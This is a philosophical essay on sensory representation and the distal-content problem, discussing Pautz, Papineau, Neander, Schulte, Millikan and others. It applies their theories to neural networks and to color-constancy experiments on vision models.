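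The argument is weakest for shape and size. Pautz points out that when a line looks twice as long, the length your brain state has the function of indicating also doubles. He still extends internalism to shape, because nothing can look colored without looking extended, and it would be strange if one theory explained the color and another the extent.

### Colors that nothing has

Suppose the brain alone determines how R-limonene smells, and smelling is a way of representing something. Then the brain alone must determine which properties an experience represents. Pautz accepts this internalist representationalism, so he thinks a brain by itself in empty space could have the same experiences as you.

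He uses that solitary brain to argue that no physical theory can say what conscious representation is:

1. The brain in empty space consciously represents roundness.
2. It has never met anything round, and none of its states has the function of indicating roundness, so no interesting physical relation connects it to that property.
3. So conscious representation is not a physical relation.

An internalist might try to avoid this conclusion by saying that we are aware of properties of our own neurons. Pautz (2017), in *The Significance Argument for the Irreducibility of Consciousness*, replies that an experience of a sphere and a cube involves roundness and squareness, and the neurons are neither round nor square in the relevant way. He therefore settles for a nonreductive view, on which there may be laws by which a brain state B makes a person represent the property f(B), for some systematic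 function f from brain states to properties. Physical facts would still determine all the facts about experience, but they wouldn't provide a definition of experience in physical terms. Nobody knows any of these laws, and Pautz admits that they make his theory more complicated than the externalist's.

He also thinks that colors and smells probably don't exist in the external world. A brain that never interacted with reflectances could hardly represent them, so the yellow it represents must be something else, and no property of lemons or neurons seems to fit. On this version, evolution gave us brains that represent the world as having qualities it lacks, because doing so was useful.

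The philosopher Umrao Sethi asks how anyone could learn what a color is like if nothing has it. Sethi's example is Buddy Burmester, a man with Charles Bonnet syndrome who drew a purple flower he had hallucinated. In Sethi's view, the experience could acquaint Burmester with purple only if something purple was really present in it. No purple flower was in the room, so it would have to be a non-physical one, and Pautz objects to that as he did to the inner picture of a hazy tiger. Pautz grants that Sethi's intuition counts for something. Conflicting with it does seem to be a real weakness of his view, though a smaller one than positing a non-physical flower would be.

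### Papineau's marks on paper

Papineau (2023), in *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, allows that Pautz's position is coherent but calls its unexplained representation "a kind of magic". He prefers to take representation out of experience altogether. On his view, seeing a red triangle consists in having certain intrinsic properties, which he writes red\* and triangle\* to distinguish them from the redness and triangularity of things in the world. In our surroundings red\* happens to correlate with red things, and this gives the experience conditions under which it is accurate. Mendelovici (2023), in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience*, reports Papineau's comparison of experiences with marks on paper, which can stand for one proposition but could have stood for another with the same shapes.

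Papineau's main argument is about causes. Seeing the mug makes you reach for it, so the experience must be a concrete event. Representing a property that nothing has seems to be a relation to an abstract entity, and Papineau denies that such relations cause anything. Alex Byrne objects that three explosions can cause three noises, even though the number three is abstract. Papineau answers that the number is not part of the cause, which is just that there was an explosion, and another, and another.

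This answer seems to help Pautz. In *An Argument Against Papineau's Qualitative View of Sensory Experience*, he suggests treating properties in the same way. When it seems to you that something is round, that is a concrete fact about you and need not involve an abstract entity called roundness. Papineau says he cannot see what would be left of representation on this proposal. He may be right that little would be left, but he needs to explain why the translation works for numbers and fails for properties.

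Pautz's own objection is that Papineau leaves space out of experience. Any correct account of seeing an orange rolling to the right must use the words "round" and "to the right", just as any account of seeing the Japanese flag must mention a round red area. A list of which neurons fire, and when, contains neither. Papineau accepts this consequence of his view and doubts the intuition behind the objection. Hardly anyone thinks that when you see a box behind an orange, the box part of your experience is farther from you than the orange part. But that example counts against the view that spatial properties are in the experience itself, and Papineau acknowledges that Pautz only says the experience represents them.

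Mendelovici agrees with Papineau that experiences are intrinsic and connected only contingently to the world, but she denies that this makes them non-representational. "Representation" can mean having truth conditions, but it can also mean having a content, in the sense of something a person thinks or experiences, like what a cartoonist draws in a thought bubble. She argues that experiences have contents in this second sense, and that their truth depends on whether the world conforms to those contents.

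She describes a brain in a vat, connected to a computer, that worries about being a brain in a vat. Its experience as of a yellow ball reliably correlates with a certain state of the computer. On Papineau's account, the experience is accurate whenever the computer is in that state. Learning this would not comfort the brain, because it wanted to know whether there was a ball.

Papineau shares the intuition but cannot make sense of "conforms". Neural or mental items don't resemble yellow balls in any straightforward way. If conforming means having the power to cause the experience, the computer has that power, so the brain is right after all. Mendelovici has no finished answer. She hopes we can refer directly to our own experiences and specify from there what the world would have to be like, but she also describes us as stuck in a "phenomenal prison". Her example shows that correlation leaves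 out something we care about, but it doesn't yet show how anything else could supply it.

### What follows for a network

Pautz, Papineau and Mendelovici argue about people and brains in vats, but we can work out what their views imply for an artificial network. The case closest to an artificial network is the brain in the vat, whose states track the registers of a computer. Suppose that an image network's states track pixel values and nothing more distal.

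An externalist who holds that sensory character consists in distal properties must say that this network has no sensory character. But the reductive formula doesn't require the properties to be distal, so a high value in the red channel could qualify. If the network had a poised state with the function of indicating that value, the network's experience would have a character consisting of properties of the pixel array. We could not imagine such an experience, but externalists can't object to that, because they already hold that pigeons, which detect ultraviolet light, experience colors we cannot imagine.

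The requirement that states be poised rules out many networks. An image classifier that outputs "mug" and stops has nothing resembling belief for its states to influence. Language models are a less clear case, because their states guide long passages of text that at least resemble reasoning. Externalists such as Tye explain experience partly in terms of thought, so they could count this in a model's favor if the reasoning is genuine. Pautz instead thinks that conscious experience grounds our most basic capacities for thought. If he is right, nobody can show that a model has experiences by first establishing that it thinks in this basic sense.

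For an internalist, whether the network has experiences depends on its internal organization, even if its states track only pixels. If that organization is of the right kind, the network might represent yellow and round things in space, like the brain in the void, without its states having any connection to lemons. Papineau would say that the pixels affect the conditions under which the network's states are accurate, but not whether it has the starred properties. On the physicalist version of his view that Pautz attacks, those properties are patterns of firing in neurons, so a silicon network would lack them unless a more abstract pattern is enough.

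Two networks could also replace the two brains in Pautz's example. Both might detect the same features of their inputs and label every picture identically, even though the activations for lemons are close to those for limes in one network and close to those for tennis balls in the other. If these networks had experiences at all, and the states had the same functions, a reductive externalist would have to say that lemons look the same to both networks, while an internalist could say that lemons look different to them.

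### An experience of tokens

It is harder to say what an experience with token numbers as its content would be like. Suppose that "mug" is number 4,512 in a model's list and "cup" is number 30,077. The model uses each number only to look up a row in a table of learned values. If we renumbered the whole list and moved the rows to match, every later activation would be the same, so it makes no difference which number a word has, or even that 4,512 is smaller than 30,077. The model also doesn't receive the shapes of the letters or the sound of the word.

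Without its number, letters and sound, all that remains of a token is which entry in the list it is, whether it matches an earlier one, and where it comes in the order. A state can be about these things, but it is difficult to see how a sensory character could consist in them. Sameness, difference and order are relations, whereas a smell seems to have a quality that stands in such relations to other smells. The lack of shape is only part of the problem, since smells have plenty of character without a definite shape. Picturing the tokens as a row of beads, with a color for each token, brings in color, shape and position from human sight. By Pautz's principle about color and extension, we cannot keep the colors and drop the shape and position.

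So when an externalist says that a language model experiences its tokens, the claim is intelligible as a claim about content but barely intelligible as one about character. Some kinds of experience may have an entirely relational character, and our inability to imagine one doesn't show that there are none. But externalism was attractive because it identified what experience is like with familiar properties, such as the red of the glaze, and externalists have no comparable properties to cite in the case of tokens.

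An internalist can do a little better, because the learned rows have structure. The rows for "mug" and "cup" will usually be more alike than the rows for "mug" and "Tuesday", however the rows are numbered. By analogy with smell, if the model has experiences, their similarities might follow similarities among its activations. These would be experiences of whatever properties the unknown laws assign to those activations. It would be misleading to call them experiences of tokens, just as, on Pautz's view, it would be misleading to say that the smell of citrus is the look of a carbon chain.

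The model's similarity structure is no evidence that it has experiences, since a table of road distances between cities has a similarity structure too. Howard and colleagues tested people who could smell and asked them which odors smelled alike. They assumed that their subjects had experiences, so their method can't detect whether a model has any.

### If externalism is false

On any internalist view, an image network could have rich experience while representing nothing beyond its pixels, or represent surface reflectance perfectly and have no experience. So we cannot conclude that a network lacks sensory character just because its states are only about pixels, and finding states about surface color would not bring us closer to finding experience.

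Papineau still needs an answer to the distality problem, because he thinks correlations give experiences their truth conditions. Red\* correlates with every link in the chain from the mug to the retina, so he has to say which link determines whether the experience is accurate. The same question arises for a network's states, whether or not the network has experiences.

Internalist representationalism also treats the properties in an experience as distal in kind, so experiments on networks can still be relevant, but as evidence about how the networks are organized. If a network's activations separate surface from illumination and represent objects as being at different distances, its organization has something in common with that of human vision. How strong this evidence is depends on laws linking organization to experience, which nobody has found.

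A more cautious externalist might accept Pautz's view of smell, pain and color but remain an externalist about shape, size and distance, where experience and the world do vary together. The distality question would then matter just as much for the spatial part of sensory character. Pautz thinks this compromise is unstable, because the yellow of a lemon fills its shape and we never see one without the other. But color and shape don't obviously need the same explanation just because they are inseparable in experience, and Pautz has no evidence about shape comparable to his evidence about smell.

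## What would make a state represent the distal thing and not the input?

White paper sends 9 units of light to a camera in a dim room, 90 under a strong lamp and 900 in the sun. Suppose an image network goes into the same internal state, R, each time. R could represent white paper, which is the obvious reading, or it could represent a list of alternative inputs (this pattern of pixels, or that one, or that one). This is the disjunction objection, and it is a problem for any theory on which a state gets distal content by staying the same while the input changes.

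### A list that always fits

To put the objection formally, let D be a distal property, and let s1, s2, … sn be all the inputs that lead to the state R, each of which D normally causes. Let S be the disjunction "s1 or s2 or … or sn". Why does R represent D rather than S?

Correlation favors S. The list contains every input that leads to R and nothing else, so

Pr(R | S) = 1 and Pr(S | R) = 1

The distal property can at best equal these scores, and it usually scores lower. White paper in a dark room doesn't lead to R, so Pr(R | D) is less than 1. A gray card under a spotlight sometimes leads to R, so Pr(D | R) is also less than 1. Unlike *dog or distant fox*, this disjunction contains only things at the system's boundary.

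Roche and Sober looked for a theory that uses only causes and probabilities to explain why a belief is about dogs, rather than about dogs-or-foxes or the retina. They tried 8 basic theories and 240 combinations of them. Some can rule out dogs-or-foxes and some can rule out the retina, but none can rule out both.

Two of the basic theories can assign the wrong content. In the first, a state's content is whatever is most probable given that the state occurs. *Dog or distant fox* then beats *dog*, because distant foxes sometimes cause the state too, and including them raises the probability. In the second, the content is whatever makes the state most probable. If dogs produce the state 72 percent of the time and distant foxes 10 percent, *dog or distant fox* scores somewhere in between, so *dog* wins. But suppose dogs produce a certain retinal pattern 80 percent of the time, the pattern produces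 the state 90 percent of the time, and the state never occurs without the pattern. Then *dog* scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the pattern scores 0.9, so the content is the retinal pattern, not the dog.

Artiga and Sebastián's *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* argues that recent informational theories don't fully solve the problem of error and that they identify what a state represents with a cause at the wrong distance.

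### What selection adds

Most proposed solutions appeal to history. Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which a state's content depends on its function, or on the function of the mechanism that makes or uses it. A trait has the function of doing something if earlier instances did it and this helps explain why selection favored the trait. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping is their function.

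Functions alone don't establish that a visual state represents the distal thing and not the input at the retina, though. If selection favored a visual system for responding to worms, and the system does this by responding to patterns of light, then selection also favored it for responding to those patterns.

Dretske (1986) found the same difficulty in bacteria. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them toward magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held near them can lead them up to their death. The bacteria are making a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate a lack of oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske saw no way to choose between these functions, because the bacteria can detect the lack of oxygen only through the field.

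### New signs of the same snake

Dretske's solution begins with an animal that can detect the same thing in several ways. Garson's example is a kangaroo rat that recognizes rattlesnakes by sight and by sound. Either cue produces the internal state R, so it would be arbitrary to say that R represents the sight rather than the sound. Dretske recognized that R could still represent *this sight or that sound*, so he added learning. The rat can learn to treat a smell as a sign of snakes, and later other cues. If R has the same content throughout the rat's life, that content can be *snake* but not a finite list of cues.

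Barry Loewer objected that the rat stops learning when it dies, so the list of signs it has learned is then complete, and R's content could be everything on that list. Dretske might add the signs that the rat could have learned but didn't, though Loewer wasn't sure that this would work.

Garson's answer seems better because it gets rid of the finite list, but it leaves another proximal candidate in place. Garson argues that functions belong to mechanisms that a whole species shares, and that no such mechanism has the function of producing R in response to one particular rat's list. The mechanism's function is to produce R in response to whatever stimuli the learning mechanism recruits. But *a stimulus that the learning mechanism has recruited* is a single description that applies throughout the rat's life and doesn't mention snakes. To rule it out, we have to appeal to the reason the learning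 mechanism recruits those stimuli, which is that they occur with snakes.

Learning is also a lot to require of perception. Many sensory systems seem to be innate, and it would be odd if their states could be wrong only after the animal had learned something. Dretske appears to have dropped the general requirement in 1988. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this reopened the question of how innate perceptual systems get distal content.

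### Means and ends

Karen Neander's theory goes directly to what a response is for. In simplified form, a perceptual state R has the content *C is present*, and not *P is present*, where P is a nearer cause, if:

1. selection favored the perceptual system for producing R in response to C; and
2. if selection also favored the system for producing R in response to P, that was because responding to P was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

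The list S fails the second condition however long it is. Toads that responded to worm-shaped patterns on the retina did well because this was a way of responding to worms, but responding to worms was not a way of responding to patterns. Neander can therefore answer the disjunction objection without appealing to learning or a rule against disjunctions.

As Garson states Neander's idea, the retinal pattern carries information about the worm, but the worm carries none about the pattern. This asymmetry holds because Neander defines information in causal terms, and causation runs only from the worm to the pattern. It would not hold if one thing carried information about another whenever it made it more probable, since a worm in front of a toad makes the pattern more probable too.

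In 2018 the philosopher Peter Schulte described a case in which the second condition seems to pick out something too far along the causal chain. In his example, an insect turns red whenever it eats potassium, and toads, which need potassium, have evolved to snap at these insects only when they are red. Responding to red is a means of responding to potassium, so under this condition the toad's state means that there is a potassium-rich snack. But Neander wanted perceptual states to represent surface properties like color and shape, not hidden ones like nutritional value. She has to change the condition or accept the hidden content. Schulte thinks the theory arguably has similar trouble with real cases of smell.

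Neander can also appeal to a test, quoted in Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, for whether an event causes a response in virtue of one property rather than another. The event must be one that would still have caused the response if it had only the first property, but not if it had only the second. The toad would snap at a red insect without potassium but not at a potassium-rich insect that wasn't red, so it responds to red.

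But a similar test favors the retina over the worm. The retinal pattern would produce the toad's state even without a worm, while a worm in the dark would not. Neander can avoid this by using the test only to choose among the properties of a single object, and using the means–end condition to choose among links in the causal chain. Garson's diagnosis supports this division. He treats the potassium case as a vertical problem, since everyone already agrees that the toad's state is about the insect.

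I think Garson is right about the insect, but the two problems are less distinct than he suggests. The potassium causes the redness, so the insect's two properties are also two links in a causal chain.

### Constancy as the mark of perception

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge uses constancy to distinguish perception from mere sensitivity. He holds that organisms have representations if their senses have constancy mechanisms for size, shape, color or motion, but that plants and bacteria have none, because calling their states representations does not help explain what they do. Burge directs this argument against teleosemantics, which he thinks implies that representations are nearly everywhere.

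Burge uses constancy to determine which organisms perceive, but constancy alone doesn't explain why a constant state is about D and not S, since some member of S is present whenever the state occurs. Schulte's own theory, also from 2018, is meant to explain this within teleosemantics.

Schulte holds that a state represents a distal thing only if a constancy mechanism produces the state and the thing is a cause that is always present when the mechanism works as it did during its evolution. An object 1 centimeter tall covers 2 degrees of a toad's visual field from about 29 centimeters away and 32 degrees from less than 2 centimeters, yet the toad's state is the same. On Schulte's account, the state represents the object because the object is present in both cases, while the retinal pattern differs.

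Schulte saw that the list of patterns also counts as always present, because one or another of its members always is. He therefore added that the content must be the most natural, meaning the least disjunctive, of the state's normal causes. This rules out S because it is a disjunction. If several natural causes remain, the content is the most immediate one, so the toad's state is about the insect's red and not its potassium.

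Garson objects to each part. He argues that constancy is only one way for many inputs to lead to one state. Seeing and hearing the same snake can also lead to one state, and Schulte's argument for constancy applies equally well to that case. Garson considers the naturalness condition ad hoc because it doesn't follow from any deeper principle about content, and he argues that the immediacy condition belongs to the vertical problem. He considers the reply that Schulte only set out to explain perceptual states, which belong to a single sense, but he thinks a more general theory is better when one is available.

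Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replied that these criticisms fail. He also rejected Garson's return to Dretske, arguing that it faces an empirical problem and a problem about changing functions. The first might arise because some perceptual systems may be unable to learn new triggers. The second might arise if every new trigger gives a mechanism a new function, since the content of R might then change with each trigger learned.

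Garson's charge that naturalness is ad hoc seems a little harsh. People usually prefer one common cause to a long list of causes when both fit the facts, and they do so outside theories of content too. A worse problem is that naturalness can wrongly favor the proximal input. In even light, as the metamers showed, the cone responses can be simpler to describe than the reflectances behind them. If a state represents its least disjunctive cause, then the state of an animal that evolved in such light is about the animal's own cones.

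### Following the brightest region

Balthazar objects that constancy mechanisms work by picking out a feature of the input that stays the same when the light changes, and that this feature is itself proximal. This objection doesn't depend on metamers.

Balthazar's example is a visual system that treats the brightest region as white and measures the others by their ratio to it. Surface A has a reflectance of 1, and surface B, beside it, has a reflectance of 0.5.

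| Lighting | Light from A | Light from B | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units on both | 6 | 3 | A white, B middle gray |
| 3 units on both | 3 | 1.5 | A white, B middle gray |
| 3 units on A, 9 on B | 3 | 4.5 | B white, A grayer |

When the light dims evenly, the system still responds to surface A with its state for white, so it has some color constancy. But whenever this state occurs accurately, A is both white and the source of the brightest region in the input, so Schulte's argument doesn't determine which of these the state represents. Under the uneven light in the last row, the white surface is not the source of the brightest region, and the state follows the brightest region.

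Naturalness doesn't obviously help, because *being the brightest region* is a relation and not a list. One could claim that reflectance is more natural because it is not a relation to anything else, but Balthazar replies that the physics behind it is also relational. For example, an electron absorbs light of a given energy only if that energy matches the gap between its level and a vacant one. Reflectance can also result from several quite different physical mechanisms, which makes it look somewhat disjunctive.

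I'm not sure that the details of electrons matter here, since a property can be simple at one level of description and messy at another. But the example shows that constancy alone is not enough to make a state represent the distal thing. Neander's means–end condition can help. If the ancestors of this visual system benefited from finding white things, then following the brightest region was a means of finding them, though one that fails in uneven light, and the state is about white surfaces.

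Balthazar also points out that Schulte's argument requires the constancy mechanism to have operated in the past. An animal's ancestors might have lived under light that never changed, with a visual system that could have handled other lighting but never had to. A single proximal pattern would then have been present on every occasion that mattered to selection, so the argument would not apply.

### What gets the frog fed

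Ruth Millikan's theory gives more weight to what happens after the state occurs. On her account, a representation passes from a producer to a consumer that acts on it. In a frog hunting flies, the visual system is the producer and the prey-catching mechanism is the consumer. The content of the frog's state depends on the past occasions when snapping helped such mechanisms to spread. It is whatever the state had to correspond to on those occasions for the snap to do its job in the usual way. The state had to correspond to food in the place where the frog snapped, since light or a retinal image would not have fed the frog.

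The older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry questions whether this excludes the nearer links in the causal chain. A frog doesn't normally catch a fly unless light from the fly forms an image on its retina, so the image seems to be a condition for success, as do oxygen and gravity. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* replies that only conditions specific to the state count, which excludes oxygen because it is there whether or not the state occurs. But the retinal image comes and goes with the state, so this reply doesn't exclude it.

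Millikan's defenders could appeal to the order of events instead. The image helps to produce the state, but once the frog has snapped, the image makes no further difference to whether it eats:

Pr(fed | snap, food and image) = Pr(fed | snap and food)

Although the input screens off the distal thing from the state, the distal thing screens off the input from success. Once we fix whether a fly is there, the image makes no further difference to whether the frog's snap gets it food. This also answers the objection that the state represents a disjunction of inputs, because a frog that snaps at any of those images when no fly is there gets no food, however many images the disjunction includes.

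However, success can depend on something too distal to be a plausible content. Paul Pietroski imagined color-blind creatures called kimu. One kimu has a mutation that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. Kimu with the mutation enjoy being in B, so they climb the nearest hill each morning to see the red of the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, B means that there are no snorf here, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Pietroski finds this incredible, since a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts that B represents fewer snorf. On Neander's theory, B represents red, because the kimu's visual system responds to red and not to the absence of snorf.

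A representationalist about color should worry about the kimu. If our ancestors benefited from seeing red only because red fruit was ripe, Millikan's theory seems to imply that the state represents ripe fruit. The look of red then couldn't consist in representing surface color, because the state wouldn't represent it. The representationalist is better off if an animal uses the same state to choose fruit, recognize mates and find its way back to a certain rock, because surface color may be all that those successes have in common.

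### From animals to networks

Philosophers developed these theories for animals. In a neural network, training takes the place of selection, since earlier changes to the weights were kept because they reduced the error. Many teleosemanticists already allow functions that come from learning, and Nicholas Shea also allows functions that come from design. Applied to a trained network, the theories suggest checking whether a state stays constant while the input varies, whether later processing uses it as a stand-in for the distal thing, and whether new cues can come to trigger it.

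### Varying the input

An experimenter can photograph the same sheets of paper under many lights and check whether the network's state for white stays the same. It is also important to keep the light from one patch fixed while changing the surface. For instance, a state that represents reflectance should distinguish black paper in the sun from mid-gray paper in a tenth of the light, if the rest of the scene gives enough clues.

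If a network passes, its state is not about the amount of light at a point or any single pattern of pixels. But no number of photographs will eliminate S, because the activations are a function of the pixels, and so some set of pixel arrays always corresponds exactly to the state. Experimenters can still eliminate particular proximal rules. If the network still treats surface A as white in Balthazar's uneven light, it isn't just following the brightest region, although it may be following some more complicated feature of the image.

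The training pictures matter as well as the test pictures. If every training picture had the same lighting, the network might still cope with other lighting, but that ability would have played no part in shaping its weights. On Schulte's theory, the ability would then not help determine what the network's states represent, just as it would not for the animal whose ancestors lived under unchanging light.

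### Changing the state

The second check is an intervention. Suppose the network estimates both the reflectance (0.05) and the illumination (1,000) in the photograph of black paper in the sun. The experimenter changes the activation to the value that normally goes with a reflectance of 0.5. If later layers use the state as a stand-in for reflectance, the network should now classify the paper as mid-gray and lower its illumination estimate to 100, because their product must still be 50. A network that had only linked the state to the word "black" would change the word but not the illumination estimate.

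This would be good evidence that the state has the role of reflectance in the network's processing. But Millikan's theory also requires an account of success, and a network's only equivalent of being fed is low training error. If the training targets are true reflectances, success depends on reflectance. A classifier trained on human labels, however, succeeds by matching the label, so its state for mugs might represent *picture that people label "mug"*.

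Networks that learn by filling in missing patches are an even harder case. If such a network tracks surfaces, it may do so only because this helps it predict pixels. The distal thing would then be the means and something proximal the end, so Neander's means–end condition would no longer clearly support distal content. Two networks could therefore respond identically to an intervention and still differ in content because they learned different tasks.

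### Adding a cue

Dretske's theory suggests training the network to detect a property it already responds to from a new kind of evidence. Black paper gets hotter than white paper in the sun, so heat is a clue to reflectance. Suppose experimenters add a thermal camera, leave the later layers unchanged, and train the earlier layers to use the new readings. If the readings then produce the same state that the pixels did, and the later layers still use it correctly, the state's content wasn't limited to the original list of pixel patterns.

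How the network learns the cue matters, because training can attach almost any input to any state. Experimenters could directly train the network to enter its state for white whenever a picture has a blue border, and nobody would conclude that blue borders are a sign of white paper. The result is informative only if the network comes to use the cue while learning a task about surfaces, without anyone specifying which internal state to use.

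Most networks also stop learning once developers fix their weights. After that, no new stimuli can become triggers, as with Loewer's dead rat. Garson's reply about the rat relied on a mechanism whose function is to recruit new stimuli. The closest equivalent for a network is the training program, which is not part of the finished network.

### Why a good probe is not enough

A probe that reads reflectance from a layer without error would show that Pr(D | R) = 1, at least for the photographs in the test. But Pr(S | R) is also 1, for any state and any network, so the probe gives no reason to prefer D to S. Inferring a state's content from probe scores alone relies on a purely probabilistic theory of content, and none of the ones Roche and Sober tried could handle both the fox and retina cases.

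A probe's failure can be more informative than its success. If no probe, even a complicated one with plenty of training data, can recover reflectance from a layer, it is hard to see how the state could be tracking reflectance.

The three checks go further than a probe, but they all examine the network as it is now, and on most of these theories content also depends on how the network got that way. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact replica of himself that comes into existence by accident. Swampman talks and acts just as Davidson would, but he has no history of selection or learning, so on standard teleosemantic theories none of his states is about anything. Many people find that hard to believe. The same theories imply that if a random number generator happened to produce the weights of a trained network, the resulting network would pass all three checks even though its states were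 not about anything.

A network's history is easier to investigate than an animal's. Nobody can observe the light in which the toad's ancestors hunted, but a developer who has kept the training pictures, the targets and the error calculation can look up what the network learned to do.

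## Do vision models represent surface colors?

Experimenters can use rendered scenes to test a network on one surface under hundreds of lights and compare its outputs with the true reflectance, which is impossible with photographs from the web. The results for color depend heavily on the network's training data.

### One equation short

Each pixel records only the product of reflectance and illumination, so a picture with N pixels gives N equations in 2N unknowns for each color channel. Corbi, Serrano-Lozano and colleagues point out in *Albedo Estimation via Latent Bridge Matching* (2026) that infinitely many combinations of reflectance and shading fit the same image.

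If one lamp lights the whole scene evenly, there are only N + 1 unknowns. That is still one too many, because halving every reflectance and doubling the light leaves every pixel unchanged. To resolve this ambiguity, a visual system has to assume something about the scene.

Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner (2026), in *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model*, discuss three cues that people seem to use. The first, local surround, compares an object with whatever is right beside it, which gives only relative reflectance. The other two are guesses about the light, based on assuming either that the brightest patch in view is white or that the average color of the scene is gray.

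Suppose evening light has a strength of 120 in the red channel, 100 in the green and 60 in the blue. White paper that reflects 0.9 of the light in each channel sends back 108, 90 and 54, and a gray card that reflects 0.45 sends back 54, 45 and 27. If the paper is the brightest thing in view, a system can divide the card's values by the paper's and get 0.5 in every channel, which is correctly gray. If the paper is replaced with a lemon that sends back 108, 80 and 12, the same rule gives 0.5, 0.56 and 2.25, which wrongly makes the card a vivid blue.

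### Scoring constancy

To score constancy, an experimenter has to know what an answer without any constancy would look like. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues used virtual reality data in which people memorized a gray lizard under neutral light and then, under a colored light, picked the same lizard out of five. One of the five, R, had the same reflectance as the original. Another, T, sent the eye the same light under the colored lamp as the original had sent under the neutral one. A person who matches surfaces picks R, and a person who matches reflected light picks T. The color constancy index is

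index = |T − match| / |T − R|

with distances measured in CIELAB, a color space in which equal distances look roughly equal to people. If T and R are 10 units apart and the match lies 8 units from T on the way to R, the index is 0.8. A match beyond R scores more than 1, because the person has overcorrected for the light. Read literally, the formula also gives 0.8 to a match 8 units from T in the wrong direction, so it makes sense only when the possible answers run from T toward R and past it, as the lizards did.

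Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*, used a version that handles answers in any direction:

index = 1 − (error in the answer) / (color shift due to the light)

If the light shifts the color by 10 units and the answer is 2 units off, the index is again 0.8. If the answer is 30 units off, the index is −2. A negative index means the error is bigger than the shift, so failing to allow for the light can't fully explain the error.

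### Many lights or one

Their experiment set the pattern for later work. The software drew an object floating in a plain room with six colored patches on the back wall. The object's surface matched one of 1,600 Munsell chips, which are standard color samples sorted by hue, lightness and strength of color. The scene was lit by one of 279 natural lights, 236 of them measured in forests. The network had to name the chip.

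Flachot and colleagues trained ten copies of a small network on pictures with all these lights, and ten more on pictures with a single standard daylight. Both groups had the same architecture, 1,600 labels and number of pictures. On new pictures of the kind each group had trained on, the fixed-light copies named 86 percent of chips correctly, and the varied-light copies 76 percent.

The order reversed when the experimenters tested the copies under four new lights. The varied-light copies had an index above 0.83 in three quarters of cases, and when they were wrong, they mostly chose a neighboring chip. Their average index was highest under yellow light, at 0.96, and lowest under red, at 0.82. Natural daylight varies mainly between yellow and blue, and nothing in training had resembled the red light. The fixed-light copies almost never chose the right chip, and their index was mostly negative.

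So training a network on surface labels is not enough to make its states track surfaces. Under one unchanging light, a surface's reflectance and the light it sends fit the labels equally well, so training can't favor either. Only variation in the light distinguishes them. But the fixed-light copies didn't track reflected light neatly either. If they had, they would have named whichever chip sends that light in standard daylight, and scored about 0. Their negative scores suggest that they had learned something that worked on familiar pictures but went badly wrong on others.

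The varied-light copies also did better than any of the simple rules. Assuming that the scene average is gray gave a median index of 0.48. Flachot and colleagues also tried dividing the whole picture by the true color of the light, which scored 0.65. A single correction for the whole picture ignores, among other things, the light that bounces between the walls and the object. The varied-light copies had a median of 1, so unlike the visual system in Balthazar's example, they weren't just following the brightest region. A more complicated rule about pixels would still fit their behavior and, according to the disjunction objection, such a rule always will.

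Removing the six patches from the back wall lowered the median to 0.62, but the ten copies depended on different patches. Masking the red one lowered one copy's accuracy by 22 percent and another's by only 2.3 percent. A description of the pixels that a copy responds to would therefore have to differ for each copy, whereas "surface with this reflectance" fits them all. That is some reason to prefer the distal description, unless we are willing to say that ten networks with the same training and nearly the same answers have ten different contents.

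### An object in the wrong room

The experimenters then cut the object out of its picture and pasted it into a picture of the room under a different light. The varied-light copies rarely gave the right chip, and their median index fell to about −1.3. One could take this as evidence that their states had represented patterns of pixels all along.

A system that represented reflectance would misjudge an object lit differently from the room around it. In a single channel, an object that reflects 0.5 of a 60-unit light sends back 30 units. If the surrounding room appears to be lit at 100 units, the system will divide 30 by 100 and estimate a reflectance of 0.3. This estimate is wrong but reasonable, since the object would need a reflectance of 0.3 to send back 30 units under the room's light. A state that represented only the 30 units would be the same, and accurate, in every room.

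The evidence partly supports this reading, on which the network has a distal illusion. The size of the error correlated with the difference between the object's light and the room's light (0.59), so the network was using the room to interpret the object. The negative index also fits this reading. If the two lights are equally far from neutral on opposite sides, a perfect illusion produces an error twice as large as the shift, which gives an index of 1 − 2 = −1. Flachot and colleagues point out that people also lose constancy when the background is misleading.

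But a correlation of 0.59 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the errors, and it concerns their size, not their direction. A stricter test would predict which wrong chip the network selects in each room.

When the object appeared alone in a black void, the median index was −3.9. Neither reading explains this, because there was no room light to misjudge and a state about reflected light would have scored about 0. The most likely explanation is that the picture was too unlike anything in training. If content depends on what happened in training, we can learn little about content from such a failure. Similarly, pressing on your eyelid makes you see spots, but this doesn't show that vision represents pressure.

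Flachot and colleagues also compared how the networks grouped the chips. In the small network's second-to-last layer, the similarities between chips matched CIELAB closely, with 88 percent of the variance explained. Larger standard networks named the chips more accurately, but the figure was no higher than 53 percent in any of their layers. Pautz's argument about smell relies on two imaginary brains that detect the same molecules but group them differently, and these networks are close to a real example for color. They show that tracking the same reflectances may not determine the similarity structure, but they don't show whether anything looks different to the networks.

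### Taking the cues away

People and networks both need cues, so Heidari-Gorji and colleagues compared how each fails without them. The human results came from 20 people, ten in a virtual office and ten in a virtual landscape. The network had learned to predict the reflectance at every pixel of rendered pictures. The researchers then further trained its second half, which turns internal activations into an output picture, on ordinary versions of the same two scenes.

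They removed the local surround by placing the lizards on a leaf that sent back the same light whatever the lamp. To disable the brightest patch, they added a bright object that always looked neutral. They shifted the scene average against the lamp in two ways, by adding colored objects and by changing the surfaces already there. The changes in the index, in percentage points and averaged over the two scenes, were:

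| Cue removed | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Local surround | −19 | −17 |
| Brightest patch | −5 | −6 |
| Scene average, by adding objects | −18 | −51 |
| Scene average, by changing surfaces | −74 | −83 |

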